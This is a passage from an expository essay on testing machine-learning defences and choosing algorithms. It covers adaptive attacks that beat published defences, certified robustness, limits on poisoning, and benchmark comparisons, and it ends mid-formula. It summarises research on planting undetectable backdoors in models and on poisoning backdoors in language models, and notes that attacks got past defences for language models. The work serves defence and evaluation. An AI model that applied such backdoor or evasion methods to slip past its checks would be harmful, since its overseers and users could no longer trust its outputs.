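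The researchers found a way to attack each kind of defence. When a defence cleaned up the image first, they ran the cleaning step as usual to get the model's answer, but calculated the gradient as if that step had left the image unchanged. This works because a cleaned image closely resembles the original. For random defences, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For long chains, they rewrote the problem using other variables that had usable gradients.

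Accuracy under attack fell to between 0% and 9% for six of the seven defences, which failed completely, and to 55% for the seventh, which failed partly. All the attacks stayed within the budgets that the defences' designers had set. The two defences that did not obfuscate gradients both used adversarial training, which means training a model on attacked images. One of them kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and the attacks did not contradict its designers' claims.

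Athalye and colleagues also listed five warning signs of obfuscation. For example, an attack that can't see inside the model does better than one that can, or an attack with no limit on its changes sometimes fails. Other researchers began to treat the absence of these signs as proof that a defence was sound. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, warn that the list does not cover every case, as Athalye and colleagues had acknowledged.

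By 2020 nearly all new defences were published with tests against adaptive attacks, which are designed to defeat the particular defence under test. Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) re-tested 13 of these defences in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* and defeated all of them. Most gave no protection, since accuracy under attack fell to that of an undefended model. The successful attacks used only well-known techniques and were simpler than those in the papers that proposed the defences. A common mistake in those papers was to reuse an adaptive attack that had defeated an earlier defence without changing it to suit the new one.

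The researchers chose the 13 defences to illustrate different ideas, so the result doesn't estimate how many published defences would fail. But they chose them before attacking them and reported every result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and Sitawarin (2025) got past 12 defences for language models as well, most of which had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

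This is a problem for any general test procedure. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that no single attack would have defeated all 13 defences and that adaptive attacks cannot be automated. AI agents that can study a defence's code and write a new attack may since have weakened the second conclusion. A procedure can require an adaptive attack in every domain, but a person or an AI agent still has to design it. A figure reported by a defence's own designer deserves little trust until a capable outsider has tried to lower it.

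### What a standard attack suite fixes

Many poor test results come from carelessness more than from a lack of ingenuity. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to prevent this (*Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, 2020). It runs four attacks with fixed settings, so the tester has nothing to tune. An image counts towards robust accuracy only if all four fail on it.

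Two of AutoAttack's four attacks improve on the most popular gradient attack, which moves the image in steps of a fixed size. A poor choice of step size can make that attack fail, so these two start with large steps and halve them when progress stalls.

The popular attack can also fail because of the way it measures error. Suppose a model gives two classes scores of 2 and 0 and converts them into a probability of 88% for the first class. The gradient of the usual error measure includes the factor 1 − 0.88 = 0.12. If the designer multiplies all scores by 100, the model makes the same decisions, but the probability rounds to 1 and the factor to 0. The attack then has no gradient to follow, and the model appears robust. Croce and Hein found a published CIFAR-10 model with this problem, and dividing its scores by a constant made the attack's result much more accurate. One of AutoAttack's error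 measures divides by a difference between scores, which cancels any such multiplication.

Croce and Hein ran the suite, which needs no tuning, on more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than the papers had reported for all but two models, and more than 10% lower for 13. The suite also makes comparisons between models much fairer.

AutoAttack is still far from domain-independent. Three of its attacks need gradients, so they don't work on decision trees. One of its error measures uses the third- and fourth-highest class scores, so it is undefined for a two-class task such as fraud detection. Because the suite is fixed, a designer can also build a defence that happens to stop it. Croce and Hein recommend it as a minimum test for new defences. The RobustBench ranking also treats AutoAttack as a minimum test. According to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically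 Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), the ranking lists both the AutoAttack result and the best known accuracy figure for each of its more than 120 models.

### Proving that small changes can't work

A certificate is a proof that no attack within a stated limit can change a result. For very simple models, a test can provide that proof. For example, if the two most effective word changes fail against the linear spam filter B, no other two can succeed.

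Neural networks are much harder to prove secure. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) explain in *Lipschitz Thinking* that deciding whether any change within a budget can fool a common type of network is an NP-complete problem, and no known method solves such problems efficiently in every case. Researchers therefore mostly use methods that calculate a safe distance for each input but may underestimate it. Certified accuracy is the share of test inputs that the model gets right and whose calculated safe distance is at least the budget.

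Certified accuracy is a lower bound on robust accuracy, and accuracy under an attack is an upper bound. If a certificate covers 45% of images and the best attack leaves 60% correct, robust accuracy is between those two figures. A second model with bounds of 50% and 55% could be more or less robust than the first, so even a proof and a good attack together may not show which of two models is more robust.

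Randomised smoothing turns any classifier f into a new classifier g that comes with a certificate. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved the best possible version of this guarantee in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. To classify an input x, g makes many copies of x and adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ to every value in each copy. It then runs f on the copies and returns the most common answer.

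Suppose there are two classes, cat and dog, and f labels a share p of the noisy copies as cat, with p above 1/2. If an attacker moves x by a distance r, the noisy copies cluster around the new point, and f may label some of them as dog. Nobody knows where f's answer is dog, so the proof assumes the worst possible f with the same p.

Only positions along the direction of the attack matter, because the noise in every other direction stays the same. The farther a point lies in that direction, the more the move raises the chance that a noisy copy lands there. The worst f therefore labels everything up to some cut-off as cat and everything beyond it as dog. Let Φ(z) be the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z, and let Φ⁻¹ be its inverse. For cat to start with a share p, the cut-off must lie at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p) from x. After the move, it is only σΦ⁻¹(p) − r from the new centre,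 so cat's share in the worst case is:

Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ)

This is above one half, and the answer stays the same, as long as:

r < σΦ⁻¹(p)

The right-hand side is the certified radius. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33, so the radius is about 1.16. A move of 1 leaves cat with at least 63% of the votes, while a move of 1.3 could reduce its share to 39%. Cohen and colleagues also proved that no one can certify a larger radius from p alone, because for any larger move some f with the same p would give a different answer.

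In practice, the tester has to estimate p from a finite number of noisy copies, so the guarantee holds with high probability, not certainty. If 100 copies all get the same label, she can be 99.9% confident only that p is above 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 when σ = 0.5. If 100,000 copies all get the same label, the radius is about 1.9, so a large radius takes a lot of computation.

More noise allows a larger radius but makes the images harder to classify, as the results of Cohen and colleagues on ImageNet show.

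| Noise (σ) | Ordinary accuracy | Certified radius | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 0.5 | 49% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 1.0 | 37% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 2.0 | 19% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 3.0 | 12% |

A radius of 1 allows one value to change from black to white, or 1,000 values to each change by 8 brightness levels out of 255.

The proof makes no assumption about f, so it holds for a decision tree as well as a neural network, and for sound as well as pictures. However, the radius is an L2 distance, so it has the same problems as other distances when moved between domains. The data must also remain usable after noise is added, as a photograph does. A program with noise added to every byte will probably not run.

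### The best certified results so far

The main alternative to smoothing is to build a network whose scores can't change quickly. A network has a Lipschitz constant of L if its list of class scores moves at most L times as far as the input does. Brau and colleagues give the certified radius, for L2 distance, as the gap between the two highest scores divided by L√2. With L = 1 and top scores of 3.1 and 1.7, the radius is 1.4/√2, or about 0.99. Computing the radius takes a single run of the model, and the result is certain.

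*Lipschitz Thinking* and *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* both appeared in October 2026. The second names smoothing and Lipschitz networks as the best current methods for L2 distance. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) scaled Lipschitz networks up to 2 billion parameters in *LipNeXt*. The table compares their best results with those of BRONet, a leading network from 2025, at a radius of 36/255 (about 0.14).

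| Images | BRONet, certified (ordinary) accuracy | LipNeXt, certified (ordinary) accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 78.3% (87.2%) | 81.7% (92.7%) |
| CIFAR-100 | 49.1% (61.6%) | 55.2% (63.6%) |
| ImageNet | 40.7% (52.3%) | 41.2% (57.0%) |

The gains were measured at a very small radius. If the change is spread evenly over the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image, each value can change by less than one brightness level. At a radius of 1 on ImageNet, LipNeXt's certified accuracy was 22.4%, up from 14.2% for an earlier Lipschitz network. Smoothing had already reached 37% in 2019, though its guarantee is weaker because it is probabilistic. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) reports higher certified accuracy than standard smoothing on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with certification nearly ten times faster.

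All of these results are for images. The guarantees also greatly reduce suitability, since LipNeXt's accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images is 57%, while the best unprotected models reach about 90%.

### Certificates against poisoning

A vote among models can provide a certificate against poisoning. The designer splits the training data into parts that don't overlap, trains one model on each part, and returns the answer most models give. A planted example goes into only one part, so it can change at most one vote.

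Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that an email is legitimate. Even if 19 planted examples each change a vote, the result is still 51 to 49. A twentieth could produce a tie. If the top two answers get n₁ and n₂ votes, the number of planted examples that certainly can't change the result is:

(n₁ − n₂)/2, rounded up, minus 1

The designer must assign each example to a part by its content, for instance with a hash function, which turns the content into a number. If the assignment depended on each example's position in the file, inserting one example at the top could move all the others into different parts. Altering an existing example counts as two changes, because it can remove the example from one part and add it to another.

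The trees in a random forest also vote, but they share training data, which is why a single planted row could sway most of them in Alparslan's experiments. If each tree had been trained on a separate part of the data, the row would have reached only one tree. But splitting a table of 2,400 rows among 100 models would leave each with only 24 rows, which would probably make them less accurate.

This certificate carries over between domains better than a radius does. It works with any learning algorithm and any kind of data, and it is measured in training examples. How hard it is to plant 19 examples still depends on the domain.

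### A limit that applies to every algorithm

No certificate can protect against unlimited poisoning. Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, proved a limit that applies to every learning algorithm. Let ε be the highest error rate the user will accept, and β the share of training examples that an attacker controls. No algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε once β reaches:

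ε/(1 + ε)

For a target of 10%, this is 0.10/1.10, or about 9%.

The proof describes two situations that produce identical training data. For example, a spam filter might serve a company that receives four kinds of email. Pill adverts are always spam and work emails are always legitimate. Either newsletters are spam and invoices are legitimate, or the reverse, and the algorithm has to learn which. It receives 1,100 examples labeled spam and 1,100 labeled legitimate, and the attacker has planted 100 in each group.

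| Training examples | If newsletters are spam | If invoices are spam |
|---|---|---|
| 900 pill adverts labeled spam | genuine | genuine |
| 100 newsletters labeled spam | genuine | planted |
| 100 invoices labeled spam | planted | genuine |
| 900 work emails labeled legitimate | genuine | genuine |
| 100 invoices labeled legitimate | genuine | planted |
| 100 newsletters labeled legitimate | planted | genuine |

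The algorithm receives the same 2,200 examples in both cases, so it can't distinguish them. If it classifies newsletters as legitimate when they are spam, the filter misses 100 of every 1,000 spam messages, an error of 10%. Any other wrong classification of newsletters or invoices produces the same error. Guessing at random doesn't help, because no guess is right in both cases.

The same argument applies outside email, because the four kinds of message could be four kinds of scan or bank transaction. It requires only that the algorithm can learn at least two rules that agree on some positive example and some negative example, and disagree in opposite directions on two others. Almost any useful learning algorithm meets this requirement. The proof also holds however much computing power or data the algorithm has. *Noise-tolerant Learning Near the Information-theoretic Bound* adds that learning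 takes many more examples just below the limit. If β falls short of the limit by Δ, the number of examples needed grows at least in proportion to ε/Δ², so cutting the gap to a tenth multiplies that part of the requirement by 100.

Unlike most security figures, the limit needs no adjustment between domains. But it is the same for every algorithm, so it can't help in choosing between them. It also applies to guarantees that must hold for every possible distribution of data. A particular data set may be much safer, as the handwritten digits were in the tests by Suya and colleagues.

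An actual algorithm can also do much worse than the limit requires. If an attacker plants examples equal to 3% of the clean data, no algorithm can be guaranteed to have an error below 3%, but the same amount of poisoning raised the linear support vector machine's error on the Enron emails by more than 30 percentage points. For common classes of rules, Kearns and Li show that choosing the rule that disagrees with the fewest training examples meets the target if β is below ε/4, although finding that rule may take too much computation to be practical. With a 10% target, the largest share of malicious examples that an algorithm can be guaranteed to withstand is therefore between 2.5% and 9.1%.

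The attacker's freedom to choose the examples makes a large difference. Kearns and Li note that if the errors are only random wrong labels, algorithms for some classes of rules can tolerate any error rate below one half.

### What a proof leaves out

A certificate covers only the attacks in its assumptions, so it doesn't protect against an attacker who rotates a photograph or makes a change slightly larger than the radius. Brau and colleagues add that a certificate shows that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. If a model confidently mistakes a tumour for healthy tissue, the certificate guarantees that it will make the same mistake on all similar scans. The Shadow Attack, an attack on certified defences covered in *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), exploits both gaps by making changes that exceed the radius but look harmless, and that lead the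 model to a wrong answer that has a strong certificate.

Other fields have more experience with this problem. CompCert is a compiler, a program that translates code for a computer to run, and its developers had proved it correct. *The HACMS program* describes how John Regehr tested C compilers with random programs and found 325 bugs, including some in CompCert. The CompCert bugs were in a part that the proof did not cover and in the proof's description of the hardware. In the part that the proof covered, six years of processor time found none of the errors that the other compilers had. The proof was clearly worthwhile, but it took testing to find where its assumptions were wrong.

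Proofs can also show that some tests are hopeless. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company wants to be able to change any decision by slightly altering the application, for example by changing the last digits of the amount requested.

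The company can build the backdoor with a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. It adds a hidden step that checks whether certain digits of the application form a valid signature for the rest, and reverses the decision if they do. Without the key, the bank has no practical chance of finding an application that triggers the backdoor, however many it tests. This method works with any model, and the researchers show that extra training by the bank may not remove the backdoor.

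A bank that could read the model's code might notice the signature check. For two simple types of network, the researchers therefore designed backdoors that stay hidden even from someone with the complete model and its training data. The company uses the correct training program on the correct data and tampers only with the program's random numbers. Distinguishing the backdoored model from one trained normally would require solving a problem that cryptographers believe no efficient program can solve. All of these results depend on standard but unproved assumptions of this kind.

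If such a backdoor exists for a training method that normally produces robust models, an attacker can make a model that is vulnerable on every input but that no efficient test can distinguish from a robust one. An efficient certification method that never certifies a vulnerable model would therefore have to reject the robust models too.

The certificates from smoothing still hold, because they apply to any f, including one with a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues propose a form of smoothing as a remedy. But the user has to know how large the triggering changes are, and a dishonest company that knows how much noise the user will add can design its backdoor to need larger changes. Alternatively, the company could be required to prove that it ran the training correctly with properly random numbers. That would deal with the tampering, but it requires much more computation than the training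 itself and is harder to apply when the company also chooses the training method.

An attacker who can only poison the data has less power. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers backdoors that enter a model only through the labels of its training examples. If the training program can learn from those labels the secret rule that triggers the backdoor, a defender with as many labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same program. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker can't install the backdoor. In experiments on four language models, the attacker could install an easy rule and the defender could recover it, but with a cryptographically hard rule both did no better than chance.

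The defender needs examples that trigger the backdoor, and those may be hard to get. Even so, a hospital that trains its own model on doubtful data is better off than a bank that buys a finished model from a company it doesn't trust. With enough examples, the hospital may be able to discover the rule behind a backdoor, whereas the bank may have no efficient way to detect one.

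## How can one tell which algorithm suits a problem?

An algorithm that resists attack is of little use if it learns its task badly. Users have dozens of algorithms to choose from, and a group of theorems from the 1990s seems to show that none can be best for every problem.

### The no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert published the best-known versions of these theorems, and a small example shows how they work. Suppose only three different emails can exist, each either spam or legitimate, which gives eight possible worlds. An algorithm learns the correct labels of emails 1 and 2 and has to label email 3. One algorithm, the copier, gives email 3 the same label as email 1, while another, the contrarian, gives it the opposite label.

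| Email 1 | Email 2 | Email 3 | Copier | Contrarian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spam | spam | spam | right | wrong |
| spam | spam | legitimate | wrong | right |
| spam | legitimate | spam | right | wrong |
| spam | legitimate | legitimate | wrong | right |
| legitimate | spam | spam | wrong | right |
| legitimate | spam | legitimate | right | wrong |
| legitimate | legitimate | spam | wrong | right |
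| legitimate | legitimate | legitimate | right | wrong |

Every algorithm is right about email 3 in four of the eight worlds. Once an algorithm has seen the labels of emails 1 and 2, only two worlds remain possible. These differ only in the label of email 3, so any guess is right in exactly one of them.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, set out the general version. Suppose there are finitely many possible inputs, two labels, and a training set that leaves out at least one input. If every way of labeling the inputs is equally likely to be the true one, then for every learning algorithm:

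average error on inputs outside the training set = 1/2

The theorem covers only error on unseen inputs, with all mistakes treated as equally bad, and it may not hold for other measures of error. One odd consequence is that, averaged over all possible worlds, using cross-validation to pick the algorithm with the highest error would work just as well as using it to pick the one with the lowest.

The usual reply is that real problems are not drawn uniformly from all possible ones. If every labeling were equally likely, past examples would carry no information about new ones. Even if a million emails offering a prize had all been spam, the next new one would still have a 50% chance of being legitimate. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite earlier researchers who called this the definition of a random universe, in which learning is impossible. In a world with some regularity, some algorithms predict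 better than others. If email 3 has the same label as email 1 in 80% of cases, an algorithm that copies email 1's label is right 80% of the time, and one that predicts the opposite label is right 20% of the time.

Wolpert knew this, and wrote that he was not claiming that algorithms perform equally well in practice. He argued that nobody can formally justify preferring one algorithm without assuming something about the world, so anyone who recommends an algorithm has to show that the real world favours it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that Wolpert has to justify his own assumption first, since weighting all worlds equally is also a claim about the world. They seem right, but a weaker claim holds without any such weighting. Any algorithm that works from data alone does badly on some problem on which another algorithm does well.

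The theorems therefore imply that no algorithm can be proved the most suitable everywhere without assumptions about the problems. One algorithm might still do best on every problem people actually have, and experiments are needed to find out whether one does.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald also point out that many standard algorithms take a set of candidate rules as input, in addition to data. They choose the rule in the set that makes the fewest mistakes on the training data. Learning theory guarantees that, with enough data and a set that is not too rich, the chosen rule will be nearly as good as the best one in the set. This guarantee has the same form in every domain, and users apply their knowledge of their own domain when they choose the set.

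### Choosing by the features of a problem

In 1976 John Rice gave the practical version of this choice a standard form, the algorithm selection problem. It has four parts:

- a collection of problems, such as data sets
- features that describe each problem, such as its number of rows
- a collection of algorithms
- a measure of how well each algorithm performs on each problem

The task is to find a mapping from features to algorithms that gives the best expected performance on new problems. *ASlib* (2015), a library of test cases for this task, adds that one must also count the time spent calculating the features. The mapping is pointless if calculating a data set's features takes longer than trying every algorithm on it.

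Meta-learning learns to predict which algorithm suits a problem by treating each past data set as one training example. The data set's characteristics are the inputs, and the algorithm that did best on it is the label.

The largest recent source of such examples is *OmniTabBench* (Jiang, Cao and colleagues, 2026), which compares boosted trees such as XGBoost, neural networks and the foundation model TabPFN on 3,030 tables. The data sets on which neural networks did best had 8,260 rows on average, and 57% of their columns held categories instead of numbers. Where TabPFN did best, the averages were 2,773 rows and 37%. Boosted trees tended to do best where the values in a column were unevenly spread, with a few far from the rest.

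These averages suggest rules of thumb, but with so many data sets even a weak tendency can be statistically significant. Herre, Tschalzev and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features*, tested whether such features help in choosing an algorithm for a new data set. They used published results for 51 carefully chosen data sets and calculated hundreds of features for each. After they corrected for the number of features tested, only two were reliably related to which type of algorithm did better.

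They then hid one data set at a time and trained a predictor on the others to predict which type would do better on the hidden one. The features gave no meaningful improvement over always naming the type that wins more often, either for neural networks against trees or for foundation models against everything else. One feature, which measures how well a typical column can be predicted from another, did help predict which of two foundation models, TabICLv2 or TabPFN-2.6, would do better. In a follow-up experiment, adding many irrelevant columns harmed TabICLv2 more than TabPFN-2.6, and turning those columns into near-copies of each other removed most of the difference.

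Fifty-one data sets are very few for testing hundreds of features, as Herre and colleagues acknowledge, so they may have missed useful rules. But they chose the two reliable features using all the data sets, including the hidden ones, which makes their one success look slightly better than it should. For now, a user can't safely pick an algorithm from a description of her data.

Instance space analysis, which Kate Smith-Miles and co-workers developed from Rice's scheme, presents the same information as a map. The analyst calculates the features of many past problems and records how well each algorithm did on them. She then reduces the features to two coordinates that show the link between features and performance as clearly as possible, so each problem becomes a point on a plane. The region where an algorithm does well is its footprint. *Instance Space Analysis of Search-Based Software Testing*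 (2023) describes a footprint by its location, area, density and purity. For example, if a footprint contains 50 past problems and the algorithm did well on 45, the footprint's purity is 90%.

A user can place her own problem on the map and see which algorithm's footprint it falls in. The map is perhaps most useful when the problem falls in an empty area, because she then knows the benchmark results are weak evidence about her case. Researchers have created artificial problems to fill such gaps, according to *Benchmarking in Optimization* (2020). In *PyHard* (2021), each point is a single example from one data set, so a hospital could see which kinds of patient are hard to classify.

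A map is useful only if its features predict performance. If they don't, as was the case for most of the features in the study by Herre and colleagues, the footprints will overlap and give little guidance. The analyst also has to decide what counts as good performance. In principle, the method could also cover security by including features such as the separation between classes, which Suya and colleagues linked to the damage from poisoning.

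### Comparing algorithms over many data sets

Without a reliable mapping from problems to algorithms, people look at which algorithm does best overall. The answer depends on how they combine the results. Here are two invented algorithms and their accuracy on four data sets.

| | Data set 1 | Data set 2 | Data set 3 | Data set 4 | Mean accuracy | Mean rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 1.25 |
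| B | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.69 | 0.95 | 0.83 | 1.75 |

B has the higher mean accuracy only because of its result on data set 4. A is more accurate on the other three data sets and so has the better mean rank.

*Statistical Comparisons of Classifiers over Multiple Data Sets* (Janez Demšar, 2006) recommends methods based on ranks. A gain of one percentage point may be trivial on one data set and a major advance on another, so averaging accuracies combines numbers that are hard to compare. Ranks avoid this problem, even when one data set is scored by accuracy and another by the error in predicted house prices.

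For several algorithms, Demšar proposed the Friedman test, which checks whether the mean ranks differ by more than chance would explain. With N data sets, k algorithms and mean ranks R₁ to R_k, the test statistic is:

χ² = 12N / (k(k + 1)) · (R₁² + … + R_k² − k(k + 1)²/4)

For A and B this is 8 × (1.5625 + 3.0625 − 4.5) = 1, well below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level. (For only two algorithms, Demšar preferred the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which also ranks the differences by size.) Four data sets are too few, because even if the two algorithms were equally good, one of them would win on all four one time in eight.

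Ranks, however, ignore the size of each difference. Most users facing an unknown problem would probably prefer B, which risks losing 0.01 for a chance of gaining 0.35. Mean ranks also depend on which other algorithms are in the comparison. Suppose a tester adds three algorithms that do worse than both A and B on the first three data sets but fall between them on the fourth. A's mean rank becomes 2.0 while B's stays at 1.75, so B now leads although neither algorithm has changed.

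Oh (2026), in *Position*, applied three checks to ten public leaderboards for language, speech, images, tables and other data. For each pair of leading models, Oh checked whether the one with the better mean won on more than 60% of the data sets, whether its average lead was larger than a fifth of the variation in that lead between data sets, and whether it would still lead if a fifth of the data sets were removed. B would fail the check on wins and pass the other two. Depending on the leaderboard, 39% to 75% of pairs failed at least one check, and the figure was about 60% for the three tabular leaderboards. The cut-offs are matters of judgement, and a model that wins by a lot on a few data sets may be what some users need. Still, first place on a leaderboard is often weak evidence that a model will be better on the next problem.

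### Does one method win everywhere?

Tabular data is a good place to look for an answer because hospitals, banks and factories all use it. Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) examined 1,053 candidate data sets to build *TabArena*, which supplied the 51 data sets in the study by Herre and colleagues. In their first results, boosted trees remained strong, neural networks matched or beat them after careful tuning, and foundation models did best on small data sets.

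Jiang and colleagues also found no overall winner. On the 1,815 data sets small enough for the version of TabPFN they used, it did best on 34.5%, neural networks on 33.9% and boosted trees on 31.6%. This near-tie is partly due to their method, which compared TabPFN's single score with the best score from several neural networks and the best from several kinds of boosted tree. They also left every algorithm at its default or standard settings. More usefully, they found that rankings based on random selections of fewer than 50 data sets varied greatly, and some neural networks and boosted trees occasionally came first.

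*TabBioMed* (Mateo-Bernadó, Polapragada and colleagues, 2026) compared 21 algorithms on 94 biomedical data sets, from patient records to gene activity. Here too, the algorithm with the best mean rank (TabICLv2, at 8.0) was not the one with the best mean score (TabDPT). The neural network TabM was third by mean rank but came last on at least one data set, while a single decision tree, which had the worst mean rank, came first on at least one. The Friedman test showed that the 21 algorithms differed overall, but pairwise tests found no significant difference among the top ten.

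Those results cover older versions of the foundation models, which have improved quickly. In September 2026 Prior Labs, the company behind TabPFN, reported that its new version ranked first on seven benchmarks (*TabPFN-3.5* (2026)). On TabArena, its strongest variant beat the best method that is not a foundation model in 96% of comparisons. *TabAbax* (2026), a report on a different model, gives the standard version of TabPFN-3.5 a mean rank of 9.2 among 99 methods on the same 51 data sets. That is a very good result, but on average about eight methods still beat it on a given data set.

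The lead shrinks when the test looks more like real use. *Beyond IID* (2026), partly written by Prior Labs staff, introduced BeyondArena, a benchmark of 142 data sets. Some of its tests use data from a later period than the training set, and others use groups the model has never seen, such as patients from a new hospital. Prior Labs ranks TabPFN-3.5 first overall on the benchmark, but tuned neural networks still do better on later data, new groups and the largest tables. When tables of more than 100,000 rows are excluded, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best of the older methods on later data and new groups.

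TabPFN-3.5 is close to being the best default for ordinary tables. This doesn't contradict the no-free-lunch theorems, because the method relies on an assumption about what real data looks like. Its developers built in that assumption by adjusting its artificial training tables to resemble difficult kinds of real data, and it should do well wherever real tables resemble the artificial ones. Its suitability is not evidence of its security, however, and planted rows easily fooled a version of TabPFN in Alparslan's poisoning tests.

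### Drift

TabArena includes only data sets that are suitable for dividing at random into training and test data. Many applications don't meet that condition, and the right division can depend on the use as well as the data. *Beyond IID* gives the example of two people with the same card payment records. One wants to find past fraud that nobody noticed, so she can test a model on a random sample of past payments. The other wants to block fraud as it happens, so he has to train on earlier payments and test on later ones. A random division would overstate his model's performance, just as mixing old and new apps does for Android malware detectors.

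In security, the data can change within days. *Machine Learning (In) Security* (Ceschin, Gomes and colleagues, 2020) cites a figure from Gmail that 68% of the phishing emails Gmail blocks differ from one day to the next. Antivirus companies may also take 20 or 30 days to settle on the correct label for a new threat. A test that retrains a detector each morning on the previous day's correct labels therefore gives it information it would not have in use.

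### Rare events

Attacks, frauds and serious diseases are usually rare, which makes a detector's alarms less reliable, just as a low share of members does for membership inference. Suppose a detector catches 99% of attacks and raises a false alarm on 1% of harmless events. If π is the share of events that are attacks, the share of alarms that are real is:

0.99π / (0.99π + 0.01(1 − π))

If a detector flags 99% of attacks and 1% of harmless events, the share of its alarms that are real depends on how common attacks are. With equal numbers of attacks and harmless events, 99% of alarms are real. With one attack for every 100 harmless events, about half are real. With one for every 10,000, about 1% are real, and the people who check the alarms would soon stop trusting them. Overlooking this is the base-rate fallacy, which Stefan Axelsson described for network intrusion detection in 2000. A detector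 with excellent error rates on a balanced benchmark may be unusable on a real network, so a tester needs to know how common attacks are where the detector will run.

### Unequal costs

Benchmark designers also have to decide how to weigh different mistakes, usually without knowing how much harm each one does. In a hypothetical example, two malware detectors each examine the same 10,000 programs, and the harm from one false alarm counts as one unit.

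| | Malicious programs missed | False alarms | Total errors | Cost if a miss costs 10 | Cost if a miss costs 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 10 | 50 | 60 | 150 | 550 |
| Detector B | 2 | 200 | 202 | 220 | 300 |

Algorithm A makes far fewer mistakes and is the better choice if a miss is 10 times as bad as a false alarm. Algorithm B is better if a miss is 50 times as bad. The two are equal when the ratio is 18.75, so a user can choose between them without knowing the exact ratio if she has a good idea of whether it is above or below 18.75.

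### Models that tie in testing

Two models can have the same test score for different reasons and then behave differently in use. Arp and colleagues showed how in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*. They combined 10,000 harmless Android apps from Google's app store with 1,000 malicious ones from Chinese stores, and trained a linear support vector machine on a published set of features. It was 99.4% accurate and caught 96.4% of the malware. When they repeated the test with malicious apps that also came from Google's store, accuracy fell only to 98.0%, but the detector caught 84.6% of the malware, missing more than four times as much as before.

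One of the model's five most important features for recognising harmless apps was the web address of Google's store, so the model had partly learned to identify which store an app came from. A detector that used only features of the apps' behaviour might have scored the same on the mixed collection and performed much better on apps from a single store. Testing both on more apps from the mixed collection would not reveal this difference. Accuracy was also a poor measure here, because labelling every app harmless would have been 90.9% accurate.

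Tied models can also differ in how well they withstand attacks, as the eight spam filters did in the Cagliari trial, and in speed. Among the ten algorithms that tied in the biomedical comparison, LightGBM took a median of 0.02 seconds to make predictions for 1,000 rows, while RealTabPFNv2.5 took 76 seconds. This difference may not matter to a laboratory that analyses one study a month, but it would matter a great deal to a bank that checks every card payment.

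### How often evaluations go wrong

The Android experiment was part of a wider study of how researchers evaluate learning-based security systems. Arp and colleagues chose 30 papers published over ten years at the four leading security conferences, on topics from malware to online scams. Two reviewers independently checked each paper for ten common pitfalls, and a third helped settle disagreements. *Pitfalls in Machine Learning for Computer Security*, a shorter version of the study from 2024, gives the share of papers in which each pitfall was fully present.

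| Pitfall | Papers |
|---|---|
| The data do not represent the real problem | 60% |
| Training uses information that would not be available in practice | 57% |
| All tests take place in the laboratory, with no discussion of practical limits | 47% |
| The performance measure does not suit the application | 33% |
| The model can succeed by using irrelevant clues | 20% |
| The comparison leaves out suitable simpler or competing methods | 20% |
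| The evaluation neglects attacks on the learning system itself | 17% |
| Labels are wrong or unstable | 10% |
| The test data influence the choice of settings | 10% |
| The interpretation ignores how rare attacks are | 10% |

The shares rise to 90% for unrepresentative data and 73% for the use of unavailable information if they include papers in which a pitfall was only partly present. Every paper had at least three pitfalls, and the papers discussed the pitfalls in only 22% of cases.

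These judgements seem fairly reliable. The reviewers agreed closely before they settled their differences, and all 49 of the papers' authors who answered a survey accepted that their own work might have at least one of the pitfalls. But the 49 came from only 13 of the papers, and on average they agreed with 63% of the findings about specific pitfalls. Arp and colleagues also chose the papers to cover a range of topics rather than at random, so the percentages are a rough guide to the field. They also don't measure how much each pitfall changed a paper's results.

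Testing a simple method alongside a complicated one can change the choice of algorithm. When Arp and colleagues re-examined a neural network that detects security flaws in program code, they found that it relied on irrelevant patterns in the data. A simple linear classifier did better on the same data set. Including such a method in a comparison takes little effort, and anyone choosing an algorithm should be wary of a complicated one that can't beat it.

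Newer research has similar problems. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) checked security papers that involve large language models against a list of pitfalls adapted to those models, such as not stating exactly which model the researchers used. Every paper had at least one pitfall fully or partly present, and the papers discussed fewer than 16% of the likely or confirmed cases.

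## Can security and suitability be combined into one score?

Anyone who tests several algorithms for both accuracy and resistance to attack will probably find that none is best at both. A combined score would make it easier to choose among them. *Measuring and Comparing Robustness of ML Algorithms Under Adversarial Attack*, from the Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon University, proposes a simple formula for such a score, intended for any algorithm and any kind of data.

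### Robustness as a share of utility

The user first chooses a utility function U, which measures how useful algorithm A's predictions are on data X. It could be accuracy, money saved or something else. An attacker then applies a manipulation M, which turns the data into M(X). The formula is:

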